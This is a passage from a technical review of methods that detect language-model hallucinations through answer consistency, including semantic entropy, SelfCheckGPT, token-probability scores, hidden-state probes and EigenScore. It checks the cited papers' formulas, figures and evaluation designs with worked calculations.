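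*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the n-gram version, which builds a simple word-frequency model from the samples and computes L, the average negative log-probability of the main response's tokens under that model. The score is 1 − exp(−L). If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.9, L is 0.105 and the score is 0.10. With a typical probability of 0.2, the score is 0.80. A high score therefore indicates disagreement with the samples. The paper describes the score as higher for more consistent answers, which contradicts its formula.

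Manakul and colleagues found that the judge version worked best, but it needs many calls to the judge, such as 160 to check an eight-sentence response against 20 samples. Their evidence comes from 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about people. They also note that one sentence can contain both a true and a false statement.

The judge version also counts an omission as disagreement. If only two of ten sampled biographies mention a birthplace, the judge will find no support in the other eight, even if the birthplace is correct. The score therefore partly measures how often the model mentions a fact.

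### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised it. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and semantic entropy measures this over the meanings of a model's answers instead of their exact wording. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three texts but 0.33 over the two meanings, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" together have a probability of 0.9.

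In the 2024 version the procedure is:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at temperature 1.
2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare each later answer with the first member of each existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
4. Estimate the probability p of each group.
5. Compute the entropy over the groups, SE = −Σ p ln p.

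The entailment model takes the question and both answers as input. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris", but on its own it isn't a statement and so entails nothing.

For example, a model might answer the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" six times, "Sydney" three times and "Melbourne" once, in various phrasings. The group probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so:

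SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score is in nats because it is computed with natural logarithms. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) uses base-2 logarithms, which give the same ten answers a score of 1.30. An alarm threshold from one paper may therefore be wrong for another paper's scores.

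Other splits of ten answers give these values:

| Sizes of the groups | Share of the commonest answer | Agreement rate over pairs | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| 3, 3, 3, 1 | 30% | 0.20 | 1.31 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 10% | 0 | 2.30 |

Agreement rate and semantic entropy can give different results for which of two questions a model answers more consistently, even when both are computed from the same groups of answers. For example, seven matching answers and three that all differ have a higher agreement rate than an even split between two answers, which indicates more consistency. They also have higher semantic entropy, which indicates less consistency, because entropy gives more weight to the number of rare alternatives.

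### Counting answers or weighting them

Step 4 has two versions. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers and counts them, so a group with six of ten answers has a probability of 0.6. The other version adds up the probabilities the model assigned to the answers in each group, then rescales the totals to sum to 1.

Suppose a model produces "Canberra" with a probability of 0.8, "It's Canberra" with 0.5 and "Sydney" with 0.3. Counting the answers gives the Canberra and Sydney groups probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and an entropy of 0.64. Weighting the answers by their probabilities gives 1.3/1.6 = 0.81 and 0.3/1.6 = 0.19, and an entropy of 0.48.

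Those three probabilities add up to more than 1 because they are length-normalised. The probability of a whole answer shrinks with every token, so long answers would otherwise get almost no weight. Farquhar and colleagues use the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. They say this has had some practical success but little theoretical justification. In the 2023 tests, length normalisation made a large difference on CoQA (questions about a supplied passage, with answers of varying length) and none on TriviaQA (trivia questions with short answers).

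Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. They used the discrete version for GPT-4, which did not expose token probabilities at the time. It is also the only version available for newer closed models that don't provide these probabilities.

In its last step, the 2023 paper instead averages −ln p over the groups without weighting each group by its probability. For the split of 6, 3 and 1, this gives (0.51 + 1.20 + 2.30) / 3 = 1.34, compared with 0.90 when the groups are weighted. Kuhn and colleagues call their formula an unbiased estimator of the entropy, but that would be true of an average over samples, where a common meaning appears more often. An average over groups can exceed the maximum possible entropy. With two meanings at 0.9 and 0.1 it gives 1.20, while the entropy of two groups is at most ln 2 = 0.69. Published "semantic entropy" scores are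 therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

### Errors in the grouping

If the entailment model wrongly splits the six "Canberra" answers into two groups of three, the score in the example rises from 0.90 to 1.31. Splitting a group with probability p into equal halves adds p ln 2 to the score, so a wrong split raises it more when the group is larger. Wrongly merging "Canberra" with "Sydney" lowers the score to 0.33.

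Farquhar and colleagues report that Llama 2 Chat 70B, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method treated the answers as different in meaning and wrongly flagged the question. They note that the difference between a year and a full date matters in some contexts but probably not in this one.

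Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. These errors add up over several comparisons. If all ten answers have the same meaning and each of the nine comparisons with the first answer has an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one false group will appear 37% of the time. Real errors are probably less evenly spread, since near-identical answers are easy to match.

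The procedure also assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, which entailment models don't guarantee. If A and C each match B but not each other, the grouping depends on which answer comes first. Starting with B puts all three in one group, with an entropy of 0, while starting with A puts C in its own group, with an entropy of 0.64.

Datta and colleagues, who work in five languages, change the grouping rule. They group answers when the similarity of their sentence vectors exceeds 0.75, so they don't need an entailment model for Bengali or Urdu. However, texts on the same topic tend to have similar sentence vectors, so the rule may merge answers that name different cities.

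Long responses need an extra step, because two biographies can mention different facts without contradicting each other. Farquhar and colleagues break a biography into single claims, have a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and collect three new answers to each question. They compute the entropy over those three answers and the original claim, then average over the questions for that claim. Every new answer has to address the point in question, which avoids the problem SelfCheckGPT has when sampled responses don't mention a claim. The scores are coarse, though, because with four answers the discrete entropy for one question can only be 0, 0.56, 0.69, 1.04 or 1.39.

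### The number of samples

If a model gives an alternative answer 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that the answer won't appear in ten samples. A tester would need 59 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

A small sample also makes the score unstable. If the model gives one answer 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, the true entropy is 0.20, but the score from ten samples is 0 in 60% of tests, 0.33 in 32%, and 0.50 or more in the rest.

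A score of 0 from ten samples therefore doesn't establish that a model will always repeat its answer. Even if other answers had a combined probability of 26%, all ten samples would still agree 5% of the time. Ten samples can distinguish questions whose answers vary a lot from those whose answers vary little, and Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 were often enough to predict errors. Some researchers avoid resampling by training probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states.

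### Temperature

Changing the temperature changes all of these scores without changing the model. Three one-token answers with the probabilities from the earlier softmax example (0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 at temperature 1) have an entropy of 0.83, which falls to 0.44 at temperature 0.5.

Researchers use different sampling temperatures. Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT, a family of open-weight models from 2022, and found that errors were easiest to predict at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures produced more varied but less accurate answers. Li and colleagues used 0.8, while Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to the sampling scheme.

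Sampling software often discards unlikely tokens as well. Farquhar and colleagues kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each step, and sampled only from the smallest set with a combined probability of at least 90%. In the example above, the first two answers add up to 91%, so the software would never draw the third. A tester who wants to find rare answers has to switch these limits off, and a report of semantic entropy should state them along with the temperature.

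### Different answers at temperature zero

Greedy decoding often gives different text on repeated runs, even though it should give the same text every time. This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can affect the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101.

Computing a logit involves adding up thousands of numbers. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the software may add the numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. This usually doesn't change the chosen token, but if the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can reverse their order. All the text that follows depends on that token, so the two responses can end up very different.

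Longer outputs are more likely to change between runs. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching, a ten-token answer would change 0.1% of the time and a 5,000-token chain of reasoning would change 39% of the time. Many of those changes would affect only the wording, but some would alter the final answer.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can fix the batch size or use software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. Customers of a closed model have no such control, and the provider may change its hardware or update the model between two requests.

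### The same-prompt baseline

A study of rewordings also needs to measure how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording. If a tester asks it once in each of two wordings, exactly one answer will be correct 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Asking the identical question twice would give the same 32%, which shows that the rewording had no effect. Without this baseline, the tester would attribute all of the disagreement to the rewording.

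Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract such a baseline for LLM judges, but the difference needs careful interpretation. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on wording A and 70% on wording B. One answer to each wording will differ in correctness 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% of the time. Two answers to A differ 18% of the time and two answers to B 42%, which averages 30%. The excess is only 4 percentage points, although accuracy differs by 20. If the accuracies on the two wordings are p and q, then:

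disagreement across wordings − average disagreement within wordings = (p − q)²

The subtraction therefore makes moderate effects of wording look very small. To measure how much wording matters, a tester should ask the question many times in each wording and compare the accuracies directly.

Faghih and colleagues use greedy decoding, which should bring the baseline close to zero, though not necessarily to zero. Even a little variation could matter for a strong model with a mismatch rate of 2% or 3%.

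### How well agreement predicts errors

Researchers usually test these measures by how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard statistic is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy with the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT and found an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings among the answers did almost as well on TriviaQA, at 0.79, but reached only 0.66 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten answers had an average of 3.89 distinct meanings for questions the model got wrong and 1.89 for questions it got right.

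Farquhar and colleagues tested six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy over the texts. In 2026, Li and colleagues got lower AUROCs for semantic entropy when they tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of questions. Their results ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 and averaged 0.71. The two studies sampled and graded answers differently, so the newer models may not be the reason for the drop. At an AUROC of 0.71, a right answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a wrong one in roughly three of every ten comparisons.

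### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is 0 when all ten answers are the same wrong answer (a self-consistent error), just as it is when all ten are correct.

To measure how often a model repeats the same hallucination, Li and colleagues drew ten answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each question in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. For about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The share for which all ten had the same meaning must be at least as high, since some repeated errors would vary in wording.

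These errors don't explain most of the method's failures in that test. If 12% of the wrong answers had the lowest possible score, 0, and semantic entropy ranked all the other answers perfectly, its AUROC would be between 0.88 and 0.94, depending on how many right answers also scored 0. The measured AUROC for this model on SQuAD was 0.705. The rest of the shortfall must come from wrong answers that varied only a little and right answers that varied a lot.

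Li and colleagues tried to make the errors detectable by retraining the models on several differently worded correct answers to each question. They hoped that a model with more varied wording would also vary its meaning when it was wrong. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SQuAD, this raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.749, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 0.720. In other cases the variety added little or nothing. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.732 to 0.803, and varied answers raised it to 0.805. For Mistral on SQuAD, ordinary fine-tuning did better than varied answers. The method is also limited to people who can retrain the model.

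Changing the prompt can expose some repeated errors. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, made an old OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, begin its answers with phrases such as "It must be" or "I am not sure but it could be". Between 83% and 90% of its correct answers stayed the same, compared with 33% to 48% of its wrong ones. The unchanged wrong answers would still have looked reliable. Whether the phrase expressed certainty or doubt made little difference.

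### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long response, an early mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues from. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied how this affects later claims in responses from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claude checked each claim by searching the web. In responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, the claim after an unsupported one was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported for the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely for the largest.

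Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first unsupported claim with that of the unsupported claims directly after it. Average entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, falling from 0.255 to 0.167 in the 8-billion-parameter model. There were also nearly four times as many later claims, so the method gave a weaker signal for most of the errors.

This result depends on how Chakrabarti adapted the method. An entailment model sorted 25 sampled responses into three groups, according to whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If a model invents a detail that appears in only one response, the other 24 fall into "neither" and the entropy is only 0.17. A low average entropy therefore doesn't show whether the samples supported the claims or ignored them. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims. Without scores for true claims at the same points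 in the responses, it can't show how many errors a detector would miss.

Chakrabarti argues that SelfCheckGPT has the same weakness because it also relies only on the model's own outputs, but reports no results for SelfCheckGPT. The two methods treat responses that omit a claim in opposite ways. For the invented detail above, SelfCheckGPT's judge version would find no support in 24 of 25 responses and give a score of 0.96, a strong warning. It would fail if the samples repeated the same false claim, so its performance on these errors remains an open question.

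### What semantic entropy was meant to detect

Farquhar and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude systematic failures of reasoning and errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception, and they say that the method does not guarantee factuality.

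On this reading, the 12% of hallucinations with identical outputs are outside the method's scope, so they don't count against it. Farquhar and colleagues also argue that arbitrary errors are a major part of the problem. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers of all kinds better than a classifier trained on hidden states, even though the classifier could in principle also detect repeated errors.

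The argument is weaker evidence of how common arbitrary errors are in ordinary use. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the supporting passages from every set of questions to induce confabulations, because the models were too accurate with the passages. A model that answers from supplied documents may make a different mix of errors. High semantic entropy is a good reason to check an answer. However, limiting the scope to arbitrary errors doesn't make a low score a good reason to trust an answer, because the user can't know which kind of error to expect.

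### Success in every run

Developers also repeat prompts to test agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as changing a customer's booking. Here the tester usually checks whether each run succeeded instead of comparing texts. The measure pass^k is the probability that all of k runs of the same task succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

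pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^2 is 15/28 = 0.54 and pass^4 is 15/70 = 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would give 0.32, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average because the observed success rate, c/n, is an estimate. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. For the same agent, pass@2 is 0.96 and pass@4 is 1. Pass@k suits tasks where someone can check several attempts and keep the best, such as writing code that has to pass a test. For a booking system that gets one attempt per customer, pass^k is more informative.

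Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different values of pass^k. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of 0.8⁸ ≈ 17%. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^8 of 80%. The second agent is easier to deploy, because its operator can learn which tasks to withhold from it.

Like correctness on all wordings of a question, pass^k mixes consistency with accuracy. An agent that fails every task every time is perfectly consistent but scores 0. Reporting pass^1 next to pass^k helps separate consistency from accuracy, since a large gap between the two scores means the agent succeeds on some tasks only part of the time. Some of this gap may come from the test itself, because many tests use another language model to play the customer, so the conversation can differ between runs from the first message.

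## Consistency estimated from token probabilities and hidden states

Because resampling takes a lot of compute, some researchers have tried to estimate from the first answer's token probabilities how much further answers would vary. Others use hidden states for the same purpose.

### Scores from token probabilities

The probability of a whole response is the chance that another sample, drawn with the same settings, repeats it word for word. The chance that another sample has the same meaning is at least as high, because other wordings can express the same answer. A high response probability therefore shows that the model is consistent, but a low one can occur even when the model keeps giving the same answer in different words.

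For a response of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual scores are:

- **Sum:** −Σₜ ln pₜ, the negative log-probability of the whole response. Its average over many sampled responses is the entropy over texts, so one response gives a noisy estimate of that entropy.
- **Mean:** the sum divided by n. Some papers call this "perplexity", although that name usually refers to its exponential.
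- **Maximum:** the largest −ln pₜ, which comes from the least probable token.
- **Token entropy:** Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) ln pₜ(v), where v runs over every token that could have come at position t. Testers then take the mean or maximum over positions.
- **Logit gap:** l₁ − l₂, the difference between the two largest logits at a position. A gap of 2 means that the top token is e² = 7.4 times as probable as the next.

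Wu and colleagues use a scaled version of the logit gap, borrowed from research on adversarial attacks. They print it as (l₁ − l₂) / ([l₁ − (l₃ + l₄)] / 2), which probably has a misplaced bracket. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but for logits of 5, 3, 1 and 1 it changes the score from 1.33 to −0.57. With l₁ − (l₃ + l₄)/2 as the denominator, the score is 0.5 before and after the addition.

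Length affects the sum, mean and maximum differently:

| Response | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token with probability 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.4 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 100 tokens at 0.95 | 5.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first response might be "Sydney" and the second a full sentence that ends in "Sydney". Each contains one doubtful token, but the mean for the sentence is a ninth as large because it also includes nine predictable tokens. The sum makes the third response look the least certain, although none of its tokens is doubtful. The maximum is the same for the first two, but a longer response has more chances to include an improbable token, which may affect only the wording.

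Token scores also count variation in phrasing as uncertainty. Suppose a model always names Canberra as Australia's capital, but begins its answer with "Canberra", "The", "It" or "Australia's" with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of the first token is 1.28, while the semantic entropy is 0. A model that answers only "Sydney" or "Canberra", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, has a first-token entropy of 0.67, so token entropy ranks the consistent model as less certain.

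The probability of the final answer can overstate consistency when a model reasons before it answers. If 60% of its chains of reasoning lead to 42 and the rest to 41, resampling gives a semantic entropy of 0.67 nats. Yet within any one chain, the final number may have a probability of 0.99, because the preceding text has already settled it. Scoring only the final answer would miss the variation, so the score also has to cover the reasoning text, which some interfaces don't return.

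Despite these problems, one answer can be about as informative as several. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested predictors of whether Qwen3-4B could solve a mathematics problem. The lowest token probability in a single answer reached a macro F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.78 for self-consistency and 0.75 for semantic entropy, each over five answers. Macro F1 averages the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over solvable and unsolvable problems. A problem counted as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right, so these scores show how well each measure predicted ability, not consistency.

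Token probabilities work better for some models than for others. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three sets of questions, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers. Without example answers in the prompt, the mean negative log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.73 for Llama, close to semantic entropy's 0.76. For Mistral it reached only 0.57, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. The correlation between mean negative log-probability and answer length was 0.84 for Llama and −0.42 for Mistral, so a length correction tuned on one model could make the score worse on the other.

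### Semantic entropy probes

A probe can estimate semantic entropy without resampling each new question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, build one as follows:

1. Generate a greedy answer to each training question and save the hidden state h at one layer and one token.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy from the size of each group.
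3. Label each question "high" or "low" according to whether its entropy exceeds a threshold.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from h:

P(high) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The regression learns the vector w and the number b. For a new question, the tester runs the model once and puts its hidden state into this formula. Training requires resampling but no answer key, because the labels come from the model's own answers.

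The threshold γ in step 3 is the one that makes each group as uniform as possible. It minimises:

Σ_low (SEⱼ − mean_low)² + Σ_high (SEⱼ − mean_high)²

Suppose four questions have entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.31 and 2.30. Splitting them after the second gives a total squared deviation from the group means of 0.54, compared with 1.94 for a split after the first and 0.93 for a split after the third. The threshold therefore falls between 0.33 and 1.31, where the total is lowest. A different set of questions would give a different threshold, so "high" entropy means high relative to the training questions.

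Kossen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models on four sets of questions. For short answers, the probes predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. They worked almost as well on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. A developer could use the prompt-based probes to decline a question without generating an answer.

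Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, but Kossen and colleagues believe that the probe for Llama-2-7B did well there largely by detecting yes-or-no questions. BioASQ includes many of these, and they usually have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible.

To check for such shortcuts, they gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates of P(high) fell too, although its training data had included no passages. This suggests that the probe follows the model's actual uncertainty. Adding irrelevant passages of the same length would be a useful control, since a longer prompt might also change the hidden state.

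Even a perfect probe of this kind would share semantic entropy's blind spot for repeated errors.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which learn from labels of right and wrong answers. Both detected errors about equally well on the data they had trained on. When the test questions came from a different set, the semantic entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

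These tests only measured how well probes transfer from one set of factual questions to another. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly different from the training data. They scored each method with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the most uncertain ones are discarded. The PRR is 1 if this works as well as discarding the worst answers first, and 0 if it works only as well as discarding answers at random.

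The table compares a small neural network on Llama-3.1-8B's middle-layer hidden states with the probability of the whole response, which needs no training:

| Training data for the probe | Short answers: probe | Short answers: response probability | Long answers: probe | Long answers: response probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
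| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe beat the response probability only when it had been trained on the same dataset. On long answers, neither method was much better than chance once the dataset changed. New probes trained on each dataset worked well on that dataset, so the hidden states still contained relevant information. But the relation between hidden states and correctness differed between datasets, so a probe trained on one dataset didn't transfer well to another.

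The size of the loss depends on how the answers are graded. The main results use AlignScore, an entailment-based measure of factual agreement. When an LLM judge graded the answers instead, the same probe scored 0.68 on familiar short answers and between 0.31 and 0.55 on unfamiliar ones. For long answers, training the probe on a judge's labels and testing it with AlignScore gave a PRR of −0.08 even on familiar data, so the two grading methods evidently apply different criteria for correctness to long answers.

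All these probes learned to predict correctness, so the results don't directly test semantic entropy probes. But they do cast doubt on two of Kossen and colleagues' design choices. Stacey and colleagues found that averaging hidden states over the response was more robust than using a single token, and that linear probes could be much less robust than small neural networks. Training probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness might make up for these weaknesses, but that remains to be tested.

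*DRIFT* (2026) reports more favourable results. It trained a detector on hidden states from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using one of four datasets at a time, and tested it on the other three. Most AUROCs were between 0.75 and 0.93 when the detector used both question and answer. These figures aren't comparable with PRR, and the datasets differ too. Stacey and colleagues found that no two papers in their survey used the same combination of datasets to test on unfamiliar data, and that 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. A high AUROC on new data is a reason to use a probe only if the probe also outperforms response probability.

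### EigenScore

EigenScore does require several answers, but it compares their hidden states instead of their texts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sample ten answers and take the hidden state of each answer's last token from a middle layer. They subtract from every vector the average of its own entries, then put the K vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. The score is:

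EigenScore = (1/K) ln det(ZᵀZ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ ln λᵢ

ZᵀZ is a K-by-K table of how strongly each pair of vectors overlaps, I is the identity matrix, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ + αI. If all the vectors point the same way, the determinant of ZᵀZ is 0, so a small α (0.001) is added to keep the logarithm finite. A higher score means the vectors are more spread out.

Two vectors of length 1 with an overlap of c give eigenvalues of 1 + c + α and 1 − c + α. Identical vectors give a score of −3.11, an overlap of 0.9 gives −0.83, and unrelated vectors give 0. The score also depends on the vectors' length. Doubling the length of two unrelated vectors raises it from 0 to 1.39, so scores from different models or layers aren't comparable.

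Chen and colleagues tested LLaMA and OPT models from 2022 and 2023. When they used Rouge-L to judge whether answers were correct, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.81 for LLaMA-7B on CoQA, compared with 0.78 for the average Rouge-L similarity between answers and 0.68 for mean negative log-probability. On TriviaQA, where most answers have one or two words, both simpler measures did slightly better than EigenScore. The main comparison didn't include semantic entropy.

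*The Illusion of Progress* included both, and which one did better depended on the grader. These are average AUROCs over three sets of questions:

| Model and measure | Graded with Rouge-L | Graded by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Mistral-7B, EigenScore | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Mistral-7B, semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 |

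Answer length probably explains much of the reversal. If the reference answer is "Canberra", the correct reply "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" has a Rouge-L score of 2 × 1 / 8 = 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so it counts as wrong. EigenScore rises with answer length (the correlation is 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral). EigenScore therefore scores better under Rouge-L when it flags long answers, even if they are correct.

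The paper's percentages exaggerate these falls because they divide by the lower score. It reports a 30.4% drop for EigenScore with Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, but the score fell from 0.873 to 0.669, which is a 23% drop from the original value.

Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length is a useful signal even with the LLM judge. With five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten Mistral answers had an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore. For Llama, EigenScore did better (0.747 compared with 0.721). A fairer test of a detector would compare right and wrong answers of similar length. When *Self-Attention as Transport* controlled for length in tests of attention-based features, AUROC fell by up to 0.28.

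Chen and colleagues also tried to detect errors that a model repeats. Before computing EigenScore, they clipped the most extreme 0.2% of hidden-state values at each end of the range because they thought such values make a model overconfident. Clipping raised EigenScore's AUROC by about 1 point, but the test covered all errors, so it doesn't show how many repeated errors clipping helped detect.

*D-Score* (2026) uses ratios between the singular values of the hidden states from a single pass. These ratios indicate how many dimensions the hidden states occupy, and computing them requires neither resampling nor a trained classifier. The method targets claims that the model's internal states mark as false or uncertain, so it isn't primarily a measure of consistency.

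### Comparing the scores with human ratings

Most of these tests measure whether a score predicts errors. Wu and colleagues tested whether a score matches people's judgements of how similar a model's answers are. They took 50 questions about short stories from CoQA and 50 real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They divided the prompts among Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, and sampled ten responses to each prompt.

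Ten responses form 45 pairs, so 100 prompts give 4,500 pairs. Each of 2,976 participants rated five pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent). The paper gives the number of distinct pairs rated as both 2,938 and 756. The larger figure fits the design better, since 14,880 ratings over 2,938 pairs is about five per pair, the stated minimum. Wu and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest rating of each pair and averaged the rest. Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's α = 0.72), but Wu and colleagues calculated it after dropping those ratings, which makes it look higher.

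They first compared the ratings of pairs with Rouge, BERTScore and two other automatic measures. BLEU counts shared word sequences, and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) turns each response into one vector, or embedding, and compares those. The rank correlations with human ratings were:

| Model and prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | Rouge | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, story questions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
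| Gemma, user prompts | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama, story questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama, user prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral, story questions | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral, user prompts | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

USE had the highest correlation overall, at 0.75, but for Mistral it did worse than BERTScore on both kinds of prompt. Mistral also wrote the longest responses, averaging 134 tokens on user prompts compared with 37 for Gemma and 46 for Llama. Length may explain part of the difference, but each prompt went to only one model, so the prompts may also have differed in difficulty.

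Wu and colleagues then defined a response's consistency as its average similarity to the other nine. For individual responses, USE had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for maximum token entropy, the best single token-based score, and 0.37 for the average scaled logit gap. Semantic entropy also did worse than USE. Its standard form gives one score per prompt, so it can't distinguish a typical response from an outlier.

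Wu and colleagues next combined 16 token-based scores: the mean, minimum, maximum and sum of each token's probability, negative log-probability, entropy and scaled logit gap. This linear ensemble reached a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.81 for USE. The result is encouraging for token probabilities, but it doesn't establish that the ensemble is better, because the ensemble was fitted to human ratings and USE was not. A fairer comparison would fit a combination of USE, BLEU, Rouge and BERTScore to the same ratings.

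The validation may also favour the ensemble. Wu and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation but don't say whether they kept responses to the same prompt together. If they split the responses at random, a test response would have about eight of the nine other responses to its prompt in the training data. Many responses were identical, so some of these would be exact copies, with the same token scores and the same human score. A linear model with 16 inputs can't memorise 100 prompts, so the ensemble's score may be only slightly inflated, but the inflation could easily exceed 0.01. Keeping all ten responses to a prompt in the same fold would remove the problem.

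Part of the ensemble's success may come from response length. When Wu and colleagues searched for the best combination of scores, the second most frequently chosen was the summed negative log-probability, which grows with length. Long responses have more room to differ, so people may rate them as less similar. Wu and colleagues don't compare the ensemble with length alone.

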